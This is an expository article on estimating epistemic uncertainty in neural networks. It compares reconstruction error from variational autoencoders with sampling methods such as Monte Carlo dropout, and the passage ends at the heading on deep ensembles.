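# Reconstruction error and sampling as estimates of epistemic uncertainty in neural networks

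## Epistemic uncertainty and the variational autoencoder

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned, and more relevant data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so collecting more data of the same kind would not remove it. High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more examples or to hand the case to a person.

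Two kinds of method try to estimate the epistemic uncertainty of a task model, which is the classifier, depth estimator or other neural network whose predictions are to be used. One trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input to a short code and reconstructs the input from it, and treats a poorly reconstructed input as one the task model has not learned. The other samples several networks, or runs one network several times with noise, and measures how much the predictions differ.

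### One curve, two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who doesn't know Swahili will give each answer a probability of one half, as for the coin, but can look up the word in a dictionary, while there is no way to find out the result of the toss in advance.

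The same contrast can occur within a single regression problem. Suppose a network has to predict a quantity $y$ from an input $x$ between 0 and 15. From 0 to 10 there are 1,000 readings, from an instrument that scatters around the true value with a standard deviation of 2. From 10 to 15 the available instrument has almost no scatter, but no readings have been taken. Around $x = 5$, a hundred nearby readings determine the average to within about $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$ (if the curve is roughly flat there), yet the next reading will still typically miss that average by about 2. A hundred times as many readings would reduce the error in the average to 0.02 but leave the scatter at 2. At $x = 12$ the noise is negligible but the curve could be almost anywhere, and a few readings would be enough to locate it. A good estimator of epistemic uncertainty therefore gives a low score at $x = 5$ and a high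 one at $x = 12$, whereas an estimator that measures noise instead gives the higher score at $x = 5$.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that someone who knew the true distribution $p(y|x)$ exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty at $x$, even if several outcomes remained possible.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the data records one feature but separate cleanly once it also records a second. In the example above, a log of the poor instrument's temperature might explain much of its scatter, and a network could then learn what had looked like irreducible noise.

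Researchers also disagree about which quantity should represent epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of the two-way split, describes a learner undecided between two models of a coin, one in which it always lands heads and one in which it always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by disagreement between the candidate models, but close to zero if measured by how many candidates remain, since only two are left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that density-based, information-based and variance-based quantities are all called epistemic uncertainty. It isolates one quantity that corresponds to reducibility by data, which is the fall in predictive uncertainty after updating on unlimited new data. Because unlimited data is never available, every practical score is only an estimate of this quantity, and can be a poor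 one.

### What a single network's output leaves out

Training picks one setting of a network's weights, though many others would have fitted the training data about as well. These alternatives give nearly the same predictions where training data is dense, but can give very different ones where it is missing. The output of the one chosen network does not show whether the alternatives agree. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) states this as a general limitation of fitting a single best set of weights.

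A regression network can have a second output, a variance, which is trained to match the size of the errors and so describes noise. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) trained such networks on 1,000 points of a wavy curve between 0 and 10, with noise that grew with $x$, and then tested them between 10 and 15. Past 10, the variance output of a single network kept rising, as the true noise did, but the average variance output of several separately trained networks went flat. No training data constrained either result, and they conclude that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty due to noise, are unreliable outside the training data.

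Classifiers already output probabilities. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results sum to one. These probabilities are not a reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty, which can be high when the top probability is 0.99 and low when it is 0.5.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of a coin whose bias is unknown. Averaging over all possible biases gives a probability of 0.5 for heads, the same as if the coin were known to be fair, so the probability alone doesn't show whether the bias is known.

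*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a network can assign a class a probability close to 1 in regions where it had no training data. The paper studies networks built from rectified linear units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A straight line away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, the class scores change linearly with distance, each at its own rate, so the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit and the top softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if two classes have scores $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$ at distance $\alpha$, the top probability is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$,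 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part in any region. It does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values are bounded. The result depends on the architecture rather than on softmax. Hein and colleagues prove that a classifier built from radial basis functions, which respond only near stored points, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its data. Softmax confidence can therefore drop on unfamiliar inputs, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it will. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), an early paper on sampling from one network, also points out that a classifier can have high softmax output and high model uncertainty at the same time.

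### How a variational autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an input $x$ to a short list of numbers called the latent code $z$, and a decoder, which maps $z$ back to something that should resemble $x$. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) replaced the single code with a probability distribution over codes. The resulting model is called a variational autoencoder (VAE).

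For each input the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$ for every dimension $j$ of the code. Together these define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, written $q_\phi(z|x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights. The next step draws a code from it:

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\odot\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Writing the draw this way keeps all the randomness in $\varepsilon$, so $z$ is a smooth function of the encoder's outputs and gradients can pass through it to train the encoder. The decoder, with weights $\theta$, turns $z$ into a distribution over inputs, $p_\theta(x|z)$, whose centre $\hat{x}(z)$ is the rebuilt input.

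Training adjusts both sets of weights to maximise, summed over the training data,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. This average, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder assigns high probability to $x$ given a code for $x$. Kingma and Welling found that drawing one code per input was enough when each training step used a batch of about 100 inputs.

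The Kullback–Leibler term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise, and for Gaussians it has an exact formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

A latent dimension with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ adds nothing to the KL penalty and gives the decoder no information about the input. One with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ carries fairly precise information and adds about 1.63. Training balances reconstruction error against this penalty, since more precise codes improve the reconstruction but raise the penalty.

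### From probability to squared error

The reconstruction term is a log-probability, while papers on reconstruction error usually report a mean squared difference. A common choice of decoder connects them. Let $p_\theta(x|z)$ be a Gaussian centred on $\hat{x}(z)$ with the same fixed variance $s^2$ for each of the $D$ numbers that make up the input. Then

$$\log p_\theta(x|z) = -\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}(z)\rVert^2 - \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi s^2)$$

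With $s$ fixed, the last part does not depend on the weights, so maximising the reconstruction term is the same as minimising the squared error multiplied by $1/(2s^2)$. Dividing the squared error by $D$ gives the mean squared error.

The choice of $s$ determines how heavily training weighs squared error against the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At $s^2 = 0.5$, one unit of squared error counts as much as one unit of divergence. At $s^2 = 0.05$, it counts ten times as much, so training favours better reconstructions even if they require more elaborate codes. The equivalence also fails for other decoders. The Gaussian decoder that Kingma and Welling describe outputs its own variance, so a large error is penalized less where the predicted variance is high. For binary data they use a different distribution.

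### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

A trained VAE yields several numbers for a new input, and it is easy to call any of them its uncertainty.

| Quantity | Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder variance | $\sigma_j^2(x)$ | The spread of codes that the encoder assigns to the input |
| Reconstruction error | $\lVert x-\hat{x}(z)\rVert^2$ | The distance between the input and its rebuilt version |
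| Evidence lower bound (ELBO) | $\mathcal{L}(x)$ | The full training objective, a floor under the log-probability of the input |

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) explains in detail the identity that gives the ELBO its name. The log-probability of an input under the whole model, $\log p_\theta(x)$, equals the ELBO plus a gap that is never negative. The gap measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the exact distribution of codes given the input, $p_\theta(z|x)$, which takes too much computation to calculate.

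Reconstruction error and ELBO can rank inputs differently. With $s^2 = 0.5$, an input with a squared error of 12 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 8 has the same ELBO as an input with an error of 3 and a divergence of 17, because both pairs add up to 20. But the first input has four times the reconstruction error. Papers that score inputs by "the VAE loss" are therefore running a different test from papers that score them by reconstruction error.

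The encoder variance has the most misleading name of the three, because it is the variance of a probability distribution but doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. It measures the spread of codes that could have produced an input, taking the decoder as given. Measuring uncertainty about the decoder itself would require a distribution over its weights, $p(\theta|\text{data})$. Kingma and Welling treated that as a separate problem in an appendix to the 2013 paper and left experiments on it to future work. A VAE trained in the standard way has one set of weights, so, like a classifier trained that way, it doesn't represent uncertainty about them. Epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows, but the encoder variance settles at whatever spread of codes fits the input, and that spread need not be small. On an unfamiliar input, the encoder variance is a network output that no training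 example has constrained.

In *Uncertainty in Latent Representations of Variational Autoencoders Optimized for Visual Tasks*, Catoni, Milone and colleagues (2024) fed a blank image to a VAE trained on patches of natural images. A blank image carries no information, so the encoder should have returned the prior variance of 1, but it returned 0.17. When they blurred chest x-rays or added noise until they were unrecognisable, a VAE trained on x-rays kept its latent uncertainty low and almost constant. These tests remove information from the image rather than from the training set, so they bear only indirectly on epistemic uncertainty. In a more direct test, a VAE trained on handwritten digits tended to interpret x-rays and natural images as digits. The standard objective does not make the encoder variance rise on images unlike the training data, but it did rise towards the prior in a modified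 VAE that Catoni and colleagues built with one extra latent variable that scales all the others.

### Out-of-distribution inputs and two yardsticks

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or kind than the training data. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato formally define detection as deciding whether a new input came from the training distribution $p^*$ or from some other distribution. A chest x-ray is out of distribution for a network trained on handwritten digits. So is a photograph from a slightly different camera for a network trained on photographs, although that network may handle it well. Being out of distribution therefore matches missing knowledge only roughly. Experimenters rely on it because they know which dataset each image came from and cannot look up a network's true epistemic uncertainty.

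Out-of-distribution detection is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random out-of-distribution input above a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two out-of-distribution inputs score 3 and 5. The out-of-distribution input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank familiar inputs higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change it. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the scores measure the amount of uncertainty.

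Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does test the amounts. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. A classifier that gave the correct class a probability of 0.9 pays 0.11, one that gave it 0.5 pays 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6. For a regression network that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty is, leaving out a constant,

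$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the prediction is off by 2, the NLL is 7.3 for a network that output $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1.2 for one that output $\sigma = 2$. If the prediction is off by only 0.5, the values are −0.2 and 0.7, respectively. NLL therefore penalizes false confidence much more than needless caution. It also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, since $\sigma^2$ has to cover both noise and ignorance.

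The VAE's reconstruction term is the negative of the NLL of the input $x$, whereas a task model is evaluated by the NLL of the outcome $y$. A raw reconstruction error doesn't give a probability for any $y$, so it must be converted into a variance or a probability before an NLL on the task can be computed.

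## The case for reading uncertainty from reconstruction error

The case for treating reconstruction error as a measure of epistemic uncertainty depends on what a network must learn before it can compress data, because the error carries no direct information about the outcome a task model has to predict. *Mitigating Bias and Uncertainty in Facial Detection Systems* (2023), a student lab exercise from MIT Introduction to Deep Learning, argues that if a model cannot reconstruct a data point well, "it has not learned that area of the underlying data distribution well", and its epistemic uncertainty there is high.

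The students work with Capsa, a software library that adds uncertainty scores to existing networks. Lolla, Elistratov and colleagues (2023) describe the library in *Capsa* and give much the same reason. They expect a VAE to reconstruct out-of-distribution, under-represented and hard-to-learn inputs badly, because its encoder maps them to less accurate codes. The paper comes from Themis AI, which develops Capsa, and directs readers to a fuller version, Capsa Pro, so its authors have a commercial interest in the method.

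### Why a failed copy might reveal a gap in the training data

A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and the VAE in the MIT exercise compresses it to a code of 32 numbers. This works only if the training photographs have a lot in common. Once the code records that a face is turned to the left under warm light, the decoder can fill in most of the pixel values. If an input has a different structure, its code records the wrong things, and the decoder fills in the rest as if the input were a training photograph.

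*DOODLER* (Kent, 2021), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Illinois, uses the example of an autoencoder trained on pictures of dogs. Its code might have dimensions for fur length and ear size but none for a jet engine. Given a photograph of an airplane, the autoencoder would produce an odd kind of dog, far from the original.

That explains why the autoencoder fails, but the user cares about the task model. To connect the two, Kent first observes that networks fail on unfamiliar inputs while remaining confident. Detecting such a failure directly requires knowing the right answer, so Kent uses failure on a second task, where no label is needed to detect it, as a warning. Reconstruction is such a task because the input is its own right answer. If both networks learned from the same data, a gap in the data should harm both.

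The argument can fail if the autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar input well. Kent presents it as a reasonable assumption that the autoencoder will reconstruct such inputs badly, but doesn't prove it. The argument can also fail if the autoencoder badly reconstructs an input that the task model handles well.

The MIT exercise also uses a broader notion of epistemic uncertainty than "what more relevant data could reduce". It includes uncertainty about inputs that are hard to learn, and gives the example of cluttered street scenes, which may remain difficult for an object detector that has seen many of them. Reconstruction error would be high whether more cluttered scenes would help or the network is too small to benefit from them.

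### From a task model to an alarm

Capsa's basic operation, which Lolla and colleagues call wrapping, takes a network that outputs a prediction and returns a version that also outputs one or more risk scores. To produce the VAE score, Capsa uses the task model's layers, by default all but the last, as the encoder. It then adds a decoder, which it builds automatically where possible by reversing the order of those layers.

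The combined network trains on the task and on reconstruction at the same time. Leaving out the weights that a user may put on each term, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{1}{D}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions $\hat{y}$, and the other two are the VAE loss with a Gaussian decoder. The layers shared by prediction and reconstruction receive gradients from all three terms. After training, a new input goes through the network once, and its score is the mean squared error between the input and its reconstruction, which can be computed without a label.

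A reconstruction error means little on its own, because its usual size depends on the network and the kind of image. The natural comparison is with errors on familiar images that the network did not train on. The network was fitted to its training images, so its errors on them tend to be somewhat too low.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A face detector receives images of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1.

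| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Its reconstruction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Face with sunglasses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Its reconstruction | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

For the ordinary face, the squared differences are 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0, with a mean of 0.005. For the face with sunglasses, they are 0.01, 0.36, 0.01 and 0, with a mean of 0.095. Suppose the user sorts the errors of 200 held-out faces from smallest to largest and uses the 190th, 0.012, as the threshold. The ordinary face passes, and the face with sunglasses sets off an alarm. Almost all of its error comes from the second pixel, where the decoder reconstructed a dark lens as bright skin.

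This threshold also flags the ten held-out faces with the largest errors, although all of them are familiar. A false-alarm rate of 5% may be acceptable for sorting a photo collection, but on a car camera that records 30 frames a second it means one or two false alarms every second. The user would then need a higher threshold or some way of combining frames.

Kent derives both from the distribution of the errors. The differences between pixels and their reconstructions are roughly Gaussian, so the mean of their squares roughly follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two parameters. The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the held-out errors determine the parameters:

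$$\alpha = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

With a mean of 0.006 and a standard deviation of 0.003, $\alpha$ is 4 and $\beta$ is about 667. 95% of the fitted distribution lies below 0.0116. Kent applies Bayes' rule to convert an error into a probability that the image is out of distribution. This also requires a small sample of out-of-distribution images, to estimate the distribution of their errors, and a guess at how common such images are.

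A test on a whole stream of images needs no such sample. Suppose 25 images from a new camera have a mean error of 0.0075, and no single error is above the threshold. If the images were familiar, the mean of 25 errors would typically differ from 0.006 by only $0.003/\sqrt{25} = 0.0006$. The observed mean is 2.5 times that distance above 0.006, and a mean that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The calculation treats the images as independent, so it overstates the evidence when they are consecutive frames of a video, which are correlated.

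### The face-detection exercise

The MIT exercise trains a small classifier to tell faces from other things. The faces come from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the other images come from non-human categories of ImageNet, a large general collection. One line of code wraps the classifier in a VAE. The students run it on a separate set of test faces, sort the faces by reconstruction score, display the 20 lowest and the 20 highest, and plot the classifier's accuracy against the score.

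The same wrapper also scores representation bias, meaning that some combinations of features are much more common in the training data than others. It makes a five-bin histogram of the training codes along each latent dimension and multiplies the frequencies of the bins a face falls into. A face in a bin with 40% of the training faces on one dimension, and in a bin with 10% on another, gets $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ from those two. Multiplying treats the dimensions as independent, but a full histogram over all 32 would need $5^{32}$ cells, far more than any dataset could fill.

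Students then draw each training face with a probability inversely proportional to its bias score, so that faces with rare features appear more often.

Lolla and colleagues compared the faces that the two scores picked out on the same task. The faces with the lowest representation often had darker skin, dim lighting or a head turned away from the camera, and the classifier was less accurate on them than on well-represented faces. The faces with the highest reconstruction error were a partly different group, with coloured lighting, sunglasses, hats and masks. They interpret this as a real difference between rarity and epistemic uncertainty, because the second group had features that hide what the model relies on.

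The evidence for that reading is a set of example images judged by eye. The images are consistent with the claim that the network had not learned such faces, and the MIT exercise lists sunglasses and hats among the dataset's rare features. They are also consistent with another explanation, that a dark lens or a brightly coloured light is hard to reconstruct pixel by pixel but hardly affects whether the classifier finds a face. Telling the two explanations apart would require the classifier's error rate on those faces.

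### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers used ordinary autoencoders to detect anomalies before anyone used the autoencoders' reconstruction error to estimate a task model's epistemic uncertainty. To detect anomalies, they train the autoencoder only on normal data and treat any input it reconstructs badly as an anomaly.

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, argued that a VAE allows a better score than the plain error. Their decoder outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the input. For each test input, the method draws several codes from the encoder's distribution, decodes each one, and asks how probable the original input is under the resulting Gaussians:

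$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\big(x \mid z^{(l)}\big), \qquad z^{(l)} \sim q_\phi(z|x)$$

An and Cho call this the reconstruction probability. It estimates the reconstruction term of the VAE's training objective, and they treat inputs with low values as anomalies.

Their best argument for using the Gaussian probability is that it handles inputs that mix different kinds of measurement. Suppose the decoder predicts one measurement with a standard deviation of 2 and another with a standard deviation of 0.1. An error of 0.5 is then a quarter of a standard deviation for the first and five standard deviations for the second. Squared error treats both errors the same, whereas the Gaussian probability accounts for the difference without hand-chosen weights.

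Two further arguments are less convincing. An and Cho assume that anomalies will give a wider spread of codes, but Catoni and colleagues found that encoder variance stayed low on unrecognisable x-rays. An and Cho also argue that using a probability makes the threshold objective, because 1% means the same for any data. For continuous data, however, the decoder gives a probability density, which changes with the units of measurement, and their algorithm still takes a threshold as an input.

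An and Cho tested the score on handwritten digits by leaving one digit out of training and treating it as the anomaly. The VAE had a higher AUROC than an ordinary autoencoder scored by reconstruction error for nine of the ten digits, though both did very poorly on the digit 1, which they could reconstruct from strokes of other digits. On network traffic records, with training on normal traffic only, the VAE's AUROC was 0.07 higher for one type of attack and nearly the same for the other three. The two methods used different networks as well as different scores, so the experiment cannot show how much of the VAE's advantage came from scoring by probability.

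Robotics researchers had a more immediate use for such a score, because a robot can act on it. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built a robot that steers with a neural network and uses an autoencoder to detect novel inputs. When it detects one, the robot reverts to a cautious behaviour that does not depend on the steering network. In familiar kinds of surroundings, the robot travelled 50% faster than an always-cautious policy. In new kinds, it safely collected training data so that the network could improve there, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should allow.

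Richter and Roy chose the autoencoder partly because they suspected that ensembles, dropout and related methods might not efficiently give accurate uncertainty estimates on inputs very different from the training data.

In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) put the task model and the autoencoder into one network. Its encoder turns a single camera image into a code of 25 numbers. Training forces one of them to match the curvature of a human driver's path, so that number serves as the steering command. The other 24 can represent whatever else helps the decoder rebuild the image, and some came to represent lane markings, other vehicles and the weather. The training data came from about three hours of driving around Boston.

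The novelty score of Amini and colleagues divides each pixel's error by a standard deviation. The method draws 20 codes for the image, decodes each one, and computes the mean and the variance of every rebuilt pixel across the 20 copies. The score is the average over all pixels $p$ of

$$\frac{\big|x^{(p)} - \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}^{(p)}]\big|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\hat{x}^{(p)}]}}$$

If a pixel has a value of 0.1 and the copies average 0.7, it contributes 12 when the copies vary by 0.05 and only 2 when they vary by 0.3. The division therefore gives less weight to errors at pixels where the decoder is known to be imprecise. Its drawback is that more variation among the copies can only lower the ratio, so a vague reconstruction is never penalized. An and Cho's reconstruction probability does penalize vagueness, because a Gaussian density includes a factor that shrinks as the variance grows.

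With a threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction error on the training frames, a network trained on daytime driving flagged 97% of night-time frames and all the frames from a camera fault that spoiled the white balance. Night and bad white balance change nearly every pixel, though, and a check on average brightness might also have caught many of the night frames. Because the threshold was set on the training frames, the false-alarm rate on new daytime footage was probably above 5%.

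Three of the researchers behind this controller, Amini, Schwarting and Rus, later applied the same kind of network to faces. *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Soleimany, Amini and colleagues, 2019) used the distribution of latent codes to reweight a face detector's training data. Overall performance rose and the gaps between groups of people shrank on a benchmark designed to reveal such gaps. Amini and Rus also co-wrote the Capsa paper, so a good part of the case for reconstruction error comes from one circle of researchers.

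### One network or two

Capsa and the driving controller attach the decoder to the task model. Kent instead trains a separate VAE on the task model's training data and leaves the task model alone. (Kent's network is a VAE mainly in name. It fixes the variance of the code and trains on mean squared error only, on the argument that this approximates the full objective, which brings it close to an ordinary autoencoder.)

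There is a better case that the attached design measures what the task model itself has learned, because the decoder shares layers with that model. If those layers turn an unfamiliar image into a meaningless code, both the prediction and the reconstruction suffer. But the decoder also has its own weights, so a poor reconstruction can result from the decoder alone.

Sharing layers also changes the task model, because training the layers for both tasks is a compromise. A classifier usually benefits from discarding details that don't affect the class, such as the colour of a wall behind a face, but a decoder needs those details to rebuild the image. Amini and colleagues had to weight the three parts of their loss so that none dominated. Their controller's steering loss on validation data was about 4.4, compared with 3.8 for a similar network that only steered. They consider the difference small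 because it corresponds to 1.4 degrees of steering-wheel angle.

A separate VAE has no such side effect, and a user can add one to a model that is already trained. But its score depends only on the images and the VAE, not on the task model. A network that detects faces and a network that estimates age would get identical scores if they had trained on the same photographs, even if one had learned its task far better.

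Kent trained a separate VAE on each image collection and tested whether its reconstruction error distinguished that collection from others. Among simple black-and-white collections (handwritten digits, letters and pictures of clothing), AUROC was at least 0.96. Among colour photographs it ranged from 0.99 down to 0.60, which is not far above guessing. Kent also ran ODIN, which tests how much a small change to the input changes a classifier's output, and DAGMM, which fits a probability distribution to an autoencoder's codes. The VAE error did better than both in most pairings, but not when the training images were celebrity faces and the unfamiliar images were other photographs.

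These experiments test whether the VAE fails on unfamiliar images. They included no task model, so they don't show whether the score predicts when a task model fails.

### Speed, labels and error maps

Speed is the practical advantage supporters mention most. An ensemble of five networks runs five times per prediction, and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with different units switched off at random, needs many runs of one network. Amini and colleagues object that some hardware cannot finish those runs in real time. The plain reconstruction error takes one run of the encoder and one of the decoder. The score Amini and colleagues propose takes one run of the encoder and 20 of the decoder, but they report that it still worked in real time. Lolla and colleagues point out that a VAE already in use for the bias score provides the uncertainty score with no added computation. A user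 who wants only the uncertainty score still has to train and run a decoder the original classifier did not need. In Capsa's benchmarks, the VAE trained faster than an ensemble but was worse at recognising out-of-distribution scenes.

Neither reconstruction error nor an ensemble's disagreement requires a label for a new input, so the absence of labels is a smaller advantage than it may seem. The methods differ in training, because a separate autoencoder can learn from unlabelled images, while every member of an ensemble needs labelled examples. But adding unlabelled images makes the reconstruction score a weaker measure of the task model's epistemic uncertainty. The autoencoder would learn to reconstruct kinds of images that the task model was not trained on, and would give them low scores.

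The error can also be traced to particular pixels. In the four-pixel example it pointed to the lens, and on a full image, a map of each pixel's squared error shows which region caused the high error. Kent also uses samples of familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how likely each pixel's error is to come from an out-of-distribution input.

Amini and colleagues drew a related map from the variation among the 20 rebuilt copies. In their sample road images, it highlighted nearby vehicles, the distant horizon and snow beside the road. They explain that a code of 25 numbers is too small to hold such details. More footage of the same roads would not enlarge the code, so on those images the map showed the code's limits rather than a shortage of data.

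## The case for measuring disagreement among sampled models

On the sampling view, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which of the many functions that fit the training data is the right one. It can be measured by collecting several of these functions and comparing their predictions for an input. If the predictions differ, the training data doesn't determine the answer, even if the input looks ordinary. It hardly matters which function is chosen when the predictions are nearly the same, however strange the input looks.

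*The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) explains why a score of how unusual an input is cannot estimate epistemic uncertainty alone. Whether an input is out of distribution does not depend on any task model. Epistemic uncertainty should follow how well a particular model generalises, so it should be high only for unfamiliar inputs on which that model performs worse. A probability density fitted to the inputs also reflects details irrelevant to the task. The paper proposes a density over the task model's hidden activations rather than sampling, but its argument counts equally against a separate VAE, whose score does not depend on the task model.

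Disagreement should also fall as data accumulates, because each new example rules out some of the functions that fitted the earlier data. Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024) tested this in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, using four one-dimensional datasets of different sizes. They used one network to generate many sets of weights for another, and the variance of the second network's predictions grew as the dataset shrank.

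### The posterior over weights

Bayesian statistics gives "all the functions that fit" an exact meaning. Let $\theta$ now stand for all the weights of the task model and $\mathcal{D}$ for its training data. A prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before training, and Bayes' rule updates it to a posterior:

$$p(\theta|\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(\mathcal{D}|\theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

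A setting of the weights has high posterior probability if it was plausible to begin with and fits the data well. The prediction for a new input $x$ averages over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y|x,\theta)\,p(\theta|\mathcal{D})\,d\theta$$

For a large network, nobody can compute either integral exactly. A grid of 100 values per weight has 10,000 settings for two weights and $100^{1{,}000{,}000}$ for a million. The output also depends on the weights in a complicated non-linear way, so no formula can replace the grid. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the denominator by visiting each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability, but they are too slow for networks with many weights.

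Practical methods therefore replace the integral with an average over $M$ settings drawn from some more convenient distribution $q(\theta)$:

$$p(y|x,\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y|x,\theta_m), \qquad \theta_m \sim q(\theta)$$

In *Integrating Uncertainty into Neural Network-based Speech Enhancement*, Fang, Becker and colleagues (2023) write both Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles in this form. The methods differ in where the settings come from.

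### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. It switches off a random subset of a network's units for each training example. Dropout is ordinarily turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani kept it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*.

Dropout in effect replaces a trained weight matrix $\mathbf{M}$ with $\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{M}\,\mathrm{diag}(z)$, where each entry of $z$ is 1 if the corresponding unit is kept and 0 if it is dropped. Every draw of $z$ gives a different network, so dropout defines a distribution over weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, in effect fits this distribution as closely as it can to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

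To use the method, one runs the same input through the network $T$ times with fresh random masks. The average output $\bar{y}$ is the prediction, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t - \bar{y})^2$$

The constant $\tau^{-1}$ represents noise, so only the second term is epistemic. Suppose four passes give 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2. Their mean is 2.1 and their variance is 0.05. If $\tau^{-1}$ is 0.1, the total variance is 0.15, of which a third is epistemic.

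The method needs no retraining if the network already uses dropout. In *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Gal tried it on a digit classifier with dropout, using twelve images of a handwritten 1 at successive rotations. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images classified as 5, the probability of 5 could be close to 1 in a single pass, but it ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over 100 passes. Gal would send such an image to a person for labelling.

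### Deep ensembles

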